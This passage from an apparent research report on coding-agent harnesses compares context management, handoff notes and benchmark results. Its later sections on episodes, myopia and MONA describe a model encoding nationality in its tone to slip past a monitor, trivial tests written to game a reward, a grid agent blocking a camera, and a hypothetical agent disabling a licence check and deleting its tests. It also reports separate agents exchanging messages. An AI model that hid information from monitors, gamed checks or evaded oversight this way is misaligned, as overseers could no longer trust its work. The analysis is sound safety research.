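Once the prompt fills half the context window, the treatment shortens old tool results. It keeps the four newest results complete and cuts older ones to their beginning and end, halving the length allowed each time a result's age doubles. In one run, this cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The treatment doesn't use a model to write summaries, and it leaves the model's own messages intact. When it detects repeated failures or constant rereading, it tells the agent to try something else. It also corrects a few predictable mistakes in commands.

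The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that Lewis ran at reduced numerical precision. SWE-bench Pro is related to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and FeatureBench tasks require implementing whole features. Lewis ran each configuration once per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Window, in tokens | Solved, control | Solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
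| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

With the smallest window, the treatment solved 17.2 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the control, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 23.7. Both configurations attempted the same tasks. The treatment alone solved 34 and the control alone solved 5, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. With the largest window, the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −5.9 to 4.7.

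Tasks from the same repository resemble each other, so the 169 tasks aren't independent pieces of evidence. When Lewis compared whole repositories and corrected for multiple tests, the gain in solved tasks remained significant on SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified. With the smallest window, three other models also solved more tasks under the same treatment: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

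On SWE-bench Verified, the control solved 59 fewer tasks when its context window was shrunk, and the treatment recovered 29 of them. That is a large effect for some simple rules about old text. However, the control is easy to beat because it stops when its window fills, and Lewis didn't compare the treatment with compaction, the obvious alternative.

The treatment also did more work, because it kept going where the control had to stop. With the smallest window it used 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with the control's 37.8 million, and on SWE-bench Pro it used three times as many. Each additional solved task on SWE-bench Verified took about 1.5 million prompt tokens, while the control averaged 0.9 million per solved task. Lewis acknowledges that the comparison doesn't measure efficiency at equal cost.

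### Thirty-five releases of one harness

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness improves as its developers work on it. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 1,750 combinations of release and task.

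There was no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved across releases. Some early releases did better than later ones, even though the later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, and sometimes more than twice as many.

Fifty tasks give an imprecise score for any one release. If a release solves half of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

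or 7 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Using the same tasks throughout removes some of this noise, and a trend over 35 releases is easier to detect than a difference between two. Even so, the result is compatible with a small improvement. SWE-bench tasks are also short, so they may not reward features meant for longer work.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.438) but use more tokens. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. These correlations don't establish causation, because developers chose what went into each release.

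All the regressions the team examined in detail had passed the project's automatic checks. Those checks test whether the harness's code works, and running a benchmark for every change would be expensive. Users may blame the model for such regressions because harness updates can install automatically. The five harness projects in the wider study released between 1.5 and 18 versions a week on average.

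### Sending the agent back to work

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the chained runs in this report. Its 112 tasks come from university programming projects, series of changes to open-source software, and lines of research whose methods build on each other. Together they contain more than 5,300 units, some of which depend on others. In a compiler project, for example, the type checker would depend on the parser. Once a unit passes its tests, those tests stay in force, so an agent that breaks the parser while writing the type checker loses credit.

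The team ran GPT-5.4 in six harnesses, with and without an outer loop that continues the work after the agent stops. The numbers below are task counts converted from the published percentages.

| Harness | Solved without outer loop | Solved with outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15 | 21 |
| Claude Code | 14 | 20 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 | 17 |
| OpenHands | 7 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 6 | 10 |
| mini-swe-agent | 5 | 8 |

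(Four of the five figures in the Claude Code row are identical to those given for a different model, Opus 4.5, so that row may contain a copying error.)

The harness made a large difference. Codex solved about three times as many tasks as mini-swe-agent, which has the simplest design. With 112 tasks, a score of 21 has a 95% interval of roughly 7 percentage points either way, so the one-task difference between the top two is too small to show which is better. The outer loop helped every harness, but each harness also did more work with it, so better use of the same budget can't alone explain the gain.

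Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with the outer loop had the best overall result, solving 28 tasks (25%). Without the loop, it solved 19.

Li and colleagues also compared a Ralph loop with three methods built into coding tools. Goal modes keep a persistent objective, and Claude Code's dynamic workflows divide the work among agents with smaller contexts. In the table, a "round" is either the initial context or a new one that begins after compaction or a restart.

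| Loop | Rounds per run | Finished work broken again, per run | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic workflows | 98.0 | 0.36 | 24.1% |
| Codex goal mode | 32.8 | 0.34 | 20.6% |
| Claude Code goal mode | 34.7 | 0.13 | 17.7% |
| Ralph loop | 13.2 | 0.17 | 7.8% |

The Ralph loop did much worse than the others, but this is poor evidence against starting with an empty context. It had by far the fewest rounds, so it may have stopped sooner. Codex and Claude Code also normally run different companies' models, so the model may not have been the same in every row. The set of tasks may have varied too, since the lower three percentages match 21, 18 and 8 tasks out of 102, whereas 24.1% matches 27 out of 112.

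Agents broke finished work under all four methods. Dynamic workflows had the most breakages per run, but they also finished the most work, so there was more to break.

### Returning to an unfinished task

A harness can also keep all the code but lose the information about what the code is for. *SWITCH-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 200 tasks from 19 Python repositories. Each task consists of several requests based on real issues and review comments. The agent either receives these requests one after another or works on parts of four unrelated tasks from the same repository in between.

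Every task has its own copy of the code, so work on one can't overwrite work on another. The tasks share only the conversation, and each agent compacts it in its usual way. With seven agents and two conditions, the main experiment has 2,800 runs.

All seven agents did worse when they had to switch between tasks, by 6.0 to 15.0 percentage points and 11.5 on average. Opus 5 in Claude Code fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 52.5% to 38.0%. Some agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or forgot what they had already done. One agent finishing its task planned to collect the changes from every copy of the code instead of submitting only the relevant ones.

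With 200 tasks in each condition, the 95% interval for a difference would be about ten points either way if the samples were independent. Pairing the tasks narrows the interval, but some of the smaller gaps could still be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all seven gaps being in the same direction. The size of the average gap is less certain, because Chang and colleagues used results from earlier runs to select the tasks. In each session, the harness also allowed a total of at most three continuations after a timeout, which is a tighter limit when the session covers five tasks.

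They then added a context manager to OpenCode. A router selects the parts of the conversation that concern the current task, and a memory records that task's requirements, progress and remaining work. The table shows the percentage solved when the agent had to switch.

| Context | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenCode | 31.5 | 43.0 |
| With the router | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| With the router and memory | 47.0 | 48.5 |

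Without switching, the full manager changed neither model's score by more than half a point. The losses therefore seem to come largely from irrelevant conversation, which the manager hides. A separate session for each task would also hide it, which supports Huntley's rule of one item per loop. But the study didn't test separate sessions, so it doesn't show that they would work as well as the router.

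### What a handoff note saves

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) comes closest to testing a progress file against none. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B starts a task from SWE-bench Verified, and the harness interrupts it after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test. The 75 tasks produced 181 handoff points. A second agent then continues from exactly the same files. It receives either nothing else, the first agent's complete log, a prose summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

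Three models took over the work, for a total of 2,172 runs. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved and the median number of steps, counting each action and each tool result as one step.

| The second agent receives | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the repository | 46.4%, 99 steps | 42.5%, 49 steps | 34.3%, 175 steps |
| Complete log | 52.5%, 41 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps |
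| Summary | 51.4%, 53 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

KC and Budathoki compared runs that started from the same handoff point and found that the notes reduced prompt tokens by 42 to 65% across the three models. The savings persisted when they repeated 40 handoff points three times each and when they used other models as the first agent.

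The effect on success was less consistent. A structured note raised Devstral's score by 10.5 points (95% interval 5.0 to 16.0), but the gains for Qwen (−0.6 to 9.4) and Gemma (−3.3 to 5.5) were not clearly different from zero. The scores include 61 handoffs where the first agent had already solved the task and the second only had to leave it working. In the 110 unfinished cases that didn't involve broken existing behaviour, agents with only the repository solved 13.6 to 23.6%, depending on the model. The best form of handoff raised this to 23.6 to 28.2%.

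Notes help most when the first agent has just reacted to a failed test. The repository contains the changed line but not the failure that prompted it. At these points, agents without notes needed the most steps, and passing on the earlier agent's context raised Devstral's success rate by up to 19.4 points.

The complete log gave the best results, but the first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the log, compared with about 10,000 with the notes. After a hundred sessions, a log like this would no longer fit in the context window. The study also tests only one handoff, and the harness has the notes written from the log after the interruption. An agent that writes its own progress file, as in Anthropic's November harness, may run out of context before writing it.

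Written state also saved work in smaller or narrower studies. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,039 tasks. Structured state helped all six find the relevant evidence in a repository, and helped most of them continue the work better. In *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), hiding progress records from a computer-use agent made it use 23.8% more calls on 40 tasks.

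*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works, describes a more general pattern in which improving one layer of an agent system often fails to improve the final result. Gemma fits this pattern, since it reached about the same success rate in fewer steps.

### Instruction files and unchecked notes

Repository context files such as AGENTS.md are also written state, but they contain standing instructions, not a record of progress. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) compared agents with and without such files on SWE-bench tasks, using files written by a model, and on real issues from repositories whose developers had written their own. Neither kind of file generally raised success rates, and the files increased the cost by more than 20% on average. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the repository didn't help them.

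*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports another null result, with no detectable difference in correctness between three strategies for supplying repository context. Two agents attempted 17 tasks under each strategy, with three repeats of each, and 288 runs received a score. Repeats reduce the noise within each task, but with only 17 tasks, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

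These results are consistent with the handoff study. An agent can learn a project's structure by reading the code, but not which fixes an earlier session tried and discarded. Context files are therefore most useful for facts the code doesn't contain, such as an unusual coding convention, and Gloaguen recommends them for that purpose.

Notes can also be wrong, and *AgentBrew* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) tested a method that checks them before storing them permanently. When Qwen3-14B fails a problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1, writes a note with advice. Qwen3-14B then tries the problem again with the note, in what the paper calls a Ralph loop. If the note leads to a correct answer, it can enter permanent storage. Otherwise, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 revises or discards it. The method borrows the idea of repeated attempts, but the experiment concerns mathematics and note-taking, not coding over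 many sessions.

| Version | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No stored notes | 71.66% | 86.12% |
| Notes without the loop | 75.58% | 84.61% |
| Notes with the loop | 75.96% | 88.17% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, unchecked notes provided nearly all the benefit. The loop added 0.38 points, or about 19 problems if the test used the usual 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, unchecked notes did slightly worse than no notes, and the loop added 3.56 points over unchecked notes. A coding harness could similarly test whether an instruction helps before keeping it for later sessions.

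### Resets, compaction and forgotten constraints

There is very little direct evidence on context resets. The closest comparison is in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), which had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reproduce an existing program called delta. After 8.2 hours, one session resumed with its conversation intact, and two new sessions started from the same code and notes.

The resumed session had one open item in its context, about syntax highlighting. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original program were about highlighting, and almost all its code changes were in the highlighter. Only one of the 173 hidden tests it was failing involved highlighting, and its score stayed at 776 out of 949. The new sessions read the notes and the manual, compared a wider range of features, and were passing more tests within half an hour.

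This looks like the tunnel vision that Lin gave as a reason for fresh starts at Cursor. It began before the session compacted its context, so a bad summary didn't cause it. But the evidence is one resumed run on one task. On two other projects, the continued session kept improving, and the new session's early lead was only about half a point.

*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to decide when to request compaction, then tests it with and without the harness carrying out those requests. The pass rate is lower when the harness ignores them, which shows that compaction itself helps, at least in a model trained to rely on it. The result might differ for a model without that training.

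Each summary may also drop some of what the user asked for. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) planted 20 project constraints in a conversation and then summarized it repeatedly, with more work between summaries. The constraints were deliberately unusual, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of 3. The results were averaged over five runs.

| Compactions | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
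| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 46% | 1% | 53% |

No constraint disappeared completely in the first summary, but more than half were gone after the third. The model then tended to use ordinary defaults, such as a retry limit of 3, which are hard to notice because they look reasonable. The work promotes a rival method of storing facts, which was some reason to choose a demanding test. A harness can avoid much of this loss by keeping such constraints in a file and adding them to every prompt.

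In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), removing only an agent's stored commitments made it abandon its own plan at almost every step. The agents failed at their tasks even with the commitments, so the experiment shows that stored plans affect behaviour but not that they improve results.

There seems to be no published experiment that follows goals through a long chain of sessions connected only by files. None of the larger studies here compares one session with many at equal cost.

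### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The largest harness effect of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark that puts an agent in interactive puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are from the same day, so the 37.2-percentage-point difference isn't progress over time. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores.

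The Next Web's headline was that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model". That goes too far, because the second harness didn't play the games without a model. Suppose Y(m, h) is the score of model m in harness h. ARC Prize's two results give

Y(Astra, OpenAI features) − Y(Astra, standard) = 37.2

This is the effect of the features on Astra. To find out whether they would help any model, one would also need

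Y(other model, OpenAI features) − Y(other model, standard)

If the second difference were also 37 points, the features would have the same effect on both models. If it were 5, most of Astra's gain would depend on the combination of Astra and these features, perhaps because Astra is better at using its own notes or because OpenAI trained it with them. The two published scores aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

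Memory seems to matter in these games. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), when the harness deleted the agent's notes before every model call, an agent without a complete log lost about four points, while one that could search such a log lost almost nothing.

None of these experiments tests multi-day coding. In a game, the agent soon sees what each action does, and it works within fixed rules. A coding agent may spend days building on a mistaken design before a test reveals the problem, and it can often edit the tests.

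### Separating the harness from the extra work

Holding the model fixed rules out a better model as the explanation for a gain, but it leaves several others. Lewis changed the view of old results, the response to repeated failures and the command safeguards together, so the figures measure only their combined effect. Switch-SWE separates the effects better by adding the router first and then the memory.

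Budget is a more serious problem. If b is the amount of computation a run uses, then Lewis and LoopsBench measured

Y(m, h₁, b₁) − Y(m, h₀, b₀)

where b₁ is usually larger than b₀. That is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether to switch on a feature and can afford the bill. It doesn't tell us whether the old harness would have done as well with the same money, which Rajasekaran's comparison of game makers also left open.

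A proper test of resets would compare them with compaction, each with and without a progress file, and give all four versions of the harness the same budget. Resets depend on the progress file far more than compaction does, so averaging the results with and without it could make resets look bad when they only need a good file.

Such an experiment is affordable for short tasks. Suppose two harnesses get different results on 11% of tasks, as Lewis's two configurations did with the largest window, and one has a true success rate five percentage points higher. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 350 tasks, or 700 runs for one pair of harnesses. Those runs would cost $87,500 at $125 each, the cost of Anthropic's audio workstation, or $14 million at $20,000 each, the cost of Carlini's compiler.

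## What counts as the episode: model, harness or task

A coding agent on its own stops when its session ends, but agents run in Carlini's loops spent two weeks on one compiler. It isn't obvious which stretch of that work counts as an episode. Safety arguments about myopic agents, which ignore everything after their episode, depend on the answer.

### The episode that training creates

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce models that perform well in order to gain power later. To answer this, he distinguishes two kinds of episode. An intuitive episode is any natural-looking unit that developers call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

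Suppose an agent's action causes a later event. That event lies within the incentivized episode if it can change the update that training makes to the model's weights in response to the action. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing after 1 July can change an update, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, though it may be far shorter.

Even in ordinary training, what a developer calls an episode can differ from the incentivized episode. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, so a developer might call each token an episode. But in a transformer, the computation for one token also feeds into predictions of later tokens, and training improves it for both purposes. A developer might also call each coding session an episode, but reward session 3 partly for whether session 4 passes its tests. The incentivized episode then covers both sessions.

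A model can end up caring about what happens after the incentivized episode, even though training directly pushes it to care only about what happens within it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. That goal may earn the same reward as the goal of collecting as many as possible in ten minutes, so training needn't correct it. Developers might even encourage long-term goals on purpose, by rewarding actions they expect to increase a company's long-term profit. Carlsmith still counts that profit as outside the episode, because the updates depend on the developers' prediction and not on the profit itself.

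His analysis mainly concerns a model that developers train directly on a reward. It also applies to an agent built around a language model if developers train the whole agent end to end. If they assemble the agent from separately trained parts, its goals may come mostly from its users. Huntley and Carlini assembled their systems this way, using models that were already trained.

### Learners that play against their past selves

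Developers can also create incentives across episodes by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. The table shows its reward in the current round.

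| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that each update used only the current reward. They intended each round to be a separate episode, and an agent that treats rounds that way should defect.

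Agents trained with REINFORCE almost always learned to defect. This plain learning algorithm makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that such algorithms compare actions within the agent's current situation and give earlier choices no credit for creating a good situation.

The result changed when the team added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Selection depended only on each learner's reward in the last round of each interval. Even so, the learners often came to cooperate more than they defected, especially in large populations with short intervals. A learner that has been cooperating enters the last round with an advantage, so selection tends to keep it.

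Cooperation could appear even without an outer loop. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. Cooperation usually earns an agent 0 while it mostly cooperates, and defection usually earns it −0.5 while it mostly defects. These averages can make cooperating look better, even though defecting gives a higher reward in either situation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Those runs began with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a cooperative first state. Without this contrived start, agents always learned to defect.

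The team's remedy was context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, although cooperation reached about 20% in one setting with a small population. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved predictions but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

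These toy systems show that an algorithm can ignore future rewards at every update while a selection process around it favours agents that invest in the future. The agent in the dilemma has a single adjustable parameter, so the results don't show how often large language models would learn something similar.

Developers of coding agents can have outer loops too. A company might train eight versions of a model on single sessions, run each in a hundred-session harness, and release the one that builds the best product. Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. That seems right here, because choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), while training involves thousands of updates.

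### Ten sessions and a notes file

Coding sessions face a similar dilemma when they write notes. Suppose ten sessions work on a project one after another, and each would normally produce 1 unit of output. Writing notes costs a session 0.1. A session that inherits no notes loses 0.3 while it works out what happened before. If w_i is 1 when session i writes notes and 0 when it doesn't, the session's output is

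y_i = 1 − 0.1·w_i − 0.3·(1 − w_{i−1})

The first session has nothing to inherit, so the last term doesn't apply to it. The total is 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 if every session writes notes and 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 if none does.

If training rewards each session only for its own output, a session gains 0.1 by not writing notes, whatever its predecessor did, so training pushes all ten sessions towards the worse result. If training rewards the total instead, writing notes adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the total in every session except the tenth, because no later session reads its notes.

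A session can gain from writing notes even if its reward doesn't cover the whole run. If notes lower the session's own output by 0.1 and raise the next session's by 0.3, and the session is credited with its own output plus γ times the next session's, then it gains from writing them whenever 0.3γ > 0.1, or γ > 1/3.

An outer loop could reverse the effect of training here as well. If one version of the model writes notes and another doesn't, the first produces 9.0 and the second 7.3 in separate runs. A developer who compares the finished products therefore keeps the version that writes notes, even though the reward for single sessions discourages writing notes.

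Context swapping would undo this. If the two versions trade places after every session, the version that writes notes never inherits any, and its ten sessions produce 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3. The other version inherits notes in every session after its first and produces 10.0. The combined output is still 16.3, but the comparison now favours the version that doesn't write notes.

A session could also reason that its predecessor had the same weights and prompt, so if it writes notes, its predecessor probably did too. That would mean an output of 0.9 instead of 0.7. But writing notes now can't cause earlier notes to exist. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a reward-seeking model would inherit from its training algorithm a way of making decisions that considers only what its actions cause. In a real harness, a session can also open the folder and check for notes.

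A simpler way to get notes from a myopic worker is to prompt every session to write them and, in training, reward each session for following its prompt. If following the prompt is worth b, a session that cares about nothing after its own end will write notes whenever b > 0.1. All ten sessions then write notes, and the project reaches 9.0. The foresight comes from whoever wrote the prompt, even though the agent seems to an observer to be making sacrifices for its future.

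Agents in existing harnesses may well keep progress files simply because their prompts ask for them and developers train models to follow instructions. Long-horizon behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a long episode. A developer could remove the instruction and see whether the agent still writes notes, but the result would be ambiguous if it did, because training may have made note-writing a habit.

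### The same weights in another harness

The episode could be the model's session, the harness's run or the user's task. One way to compare these candidates is to keep the model's weights fixed and change the harness.

The argument for defining the episode by the model is that most harnesses start after the model's training is over. Carlini's loops started Opus 4.6 nearly 2,000 times without changing its weights, so they can't have trained it to care about the next session. A developer could move the same model from a Ralph loop to Anthropic's stop-hook plugin and then to Cursor's tree of planners without changing the incentivized episode.

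But training also requires a harness. Cursor trains Composer in the harness its customers use, and methods that assign reward across segments treat several context windows as one attempt. In both cases, the training harness helped determine where the episode ended. Cursor also trains on its customers' work, so changing the deployed harness could change the episode for later versions of the model. The incentivized episode is a poor guide to how long a system will pursue a goal, because the same weights can stop after one session or continue for two weeks.

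The best argument for defining the episode by the harness is that, in a chain of coding sessions, the harness determines when the context ends, what survives and whether work resumes. In a game, by contrast, an episode usually ends when the environment resets and nothing carries over. An episode defined by the harness changes when the harness does, as it should if the aim is to predict the system's behaviour. But a deployed run normally ends without a training reward, so its length doesn't show what training gave the model an incentive to do.

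The harness's boundary is also a design choice. Anthropic's Managed Agents service originally kept the harness, the agent's working files and the record of events in one container, so the whole session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then separated these parts so that one could fail without the others. A session is now a log, and the harness adds every event to it. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and resumes from the last event.

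Suppose Managed Agents is porting a program and the harness crashes. A replacement reads the log and continues from the next event. Later, Anthropic installs a new harness that compacts the context differently, and it continues from the same log. Three harness processes have worked on the port, and the model may have filled a dozen context windows, but there has been only one session. Anthropic defined a session this way so that a crash wouldn't destroy work, a reason unrelated to what training rewarded.

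Anthropic also defines "session" in more than one way. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a session as a running agent instance that performs a specific task. The product announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, describes a feature, then still in research preview, that lets users define outcomes and success criteria. Claude evaluates its own work and continues until it meets them. The work then ends when the criteria are met, however many contexts or processes it took.

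This supports the third answer, that the episode is the task. Users and verifiers judge the finished product. Sumner wanted to know whether Bun passed its tests, and he would have asked the same question if he had used a Ralph loop. The task stays the same whatever the harness, but it would also stay the same with a different model or with human programmers, so treating it as the episode reveals little about any particular agent.

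Tasks also lack a clear end. For example, by nearly eight weeks after Sumner merged the port, Bun's team had found 19 regressions. A user's judgment of the result affects the model's incentives only if it is used in training, in which case it is already part of the incentivized episode.

The incentivized episode is the right one to use in safety arguments about myopia, as long as it includes the effects of the training harness and of any selection between versions. The harness is a better guide to how long the system can keep working towards a goal. Confusing the two can lead to a serious mistake, such as concluding that a system can't carry out a two-week plan because its training episodes lasted ten minutes.

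### What myopia still protects against

Suppose each session really is a separate episode in training, and the model has learned no longer-term goals. According to Carlsmith, such a model has no reason to help with a takeover that happens after the episode. He adds that if it has a harmful goal limited to the episode, it will tend to reveal that goal in a test, because it doesn't care whether developers modify it afterwards. He warns that long episodes are less reassuring, since a model could then hide its goals to avoid being shut down before the episode ends.

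A loop weakens this argument because it supplies the memory and persistence that the model lacks. Suppose that in session 4 the model can't get a program's licence check to work, so it writes "switch off the licence check" in the task list. In session 5 it follows the list. In session 6 it finds that the tests for the check now fail and deletes them. The system has carried out a harmful plan over three sessions, although the model never had a goal that extended beyond its current session.

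Small risks also accumulate over a long chain of sessions. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful shortcut in each session, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that incidents in 2026 led the company to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of only single ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, found supposedly separate agents exchanging messages.

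One reply is that people can read and correct the plan in the licence example, because it is kept in files. A myopic session may write a bad instruction, but it gains nothing by disguising the instruction for a later session to decode, because it earns no reward for what the later session does. This protection holds only if training never rewards the two sessions jointly.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when training rewards two steps jointly. In one experiment with a small handoff, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time, so secretly passing on the nationality would earn more reward.

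With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewritten text earned credit for the later decision, and the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whose loan was supposed to be approved, and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost nothing. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. When training rewarded the two steps separately, the model didn't learn to do this.

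The monitor probably didn't cause the disguise. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The result is still relevant to training across compactions, which also rewards a summary for what happens after it. It doesn't show that such training makes coding agents hide information, because a coding summary can normally state whatever the agent needs in the next context. But if a harness did forbid some information in the notes, a monitor that checked only their literal content might miss it.

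### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to train agents that act with the future in mind without rewarding them for later results. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards an agent can expect later, but with MONA the agent learns to maximize only

r_now + r_approval

where r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. By Carlsmith's definition, the episode is still a single step, because he excludes predictions.

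Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a bad action look useful.

The method also fixes a weakness in the notes example. A session rewarded for obedience gets the reward for any notes, even bad ones. Suppose a session can write perfunctory notes that lower its own reward by only 0.02 but raise its successor's by only 0.05. The table shows how much each choice adds to the session's reward.

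| The session writes | Own output only | Plus 0.15 for any notes | Plus the overseer's estimate of the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfunctory notes | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Useful notes | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With the reward for obedience, every session writes perfunctory notes and the project produces 7.55, barely more than with no notes. If the overseer can tell useful notes from perfunctory ones, a reward for approval leads every session to write useful notes and raises the project's output to 9.0.

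A second experiment is closer to coding. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then a solution that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests. The model's measured reward was high, but its solutions did badly on tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the solutions were better. The setting was artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. But a harness in which one session writes the tests for the next creates the same incentive to write trivial tests if training rewards both sessions together.

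Approval works only if it doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the team calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The trained model learned to write in a tone that influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who graded progress notes by running the next session and counting passed tests could create a similar problem, because notes that explain how to fool the tests would get a high grade.

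The overseer must also be able to judge each step. A coding session contains many tool calls, so if the whole session is treated as a single step, an agent could use tricks that span several calls. For example, it could loosen a test in its fifth call and benefit in its fiftieth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

In their third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera to score twice instead of once. It was more likely to do so when trained with a longer horizon. But it also needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval contained a lot of random error.

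This advice conflicts with how harnesses have developed. An overseer can plausibly check a 5-to-15-minute session from Anthropic's November harness. But Opus 4.6 worked on an audio workstation for over two hours before the first evaluation, which is much harder to judge as one step. Developers who remove sprints and resets because newer models no longer need them also remove natural places to give approval.

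An agent trained with MONA also won't learn an excellent strategy that looks wrong to the overseer, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems available in January 2025, six months before Huntley published the Ralph loop. They suggested better monitoring first.

MONA also removes only the incentives that come from reinforcement learning. A model may have acquired long-term goals in another way, for example when its developers trained it to have a particular character. Approval wouldn't necessarily remove those goals, and a harness that keeps notes between sessions would give the model a way to pursue them.
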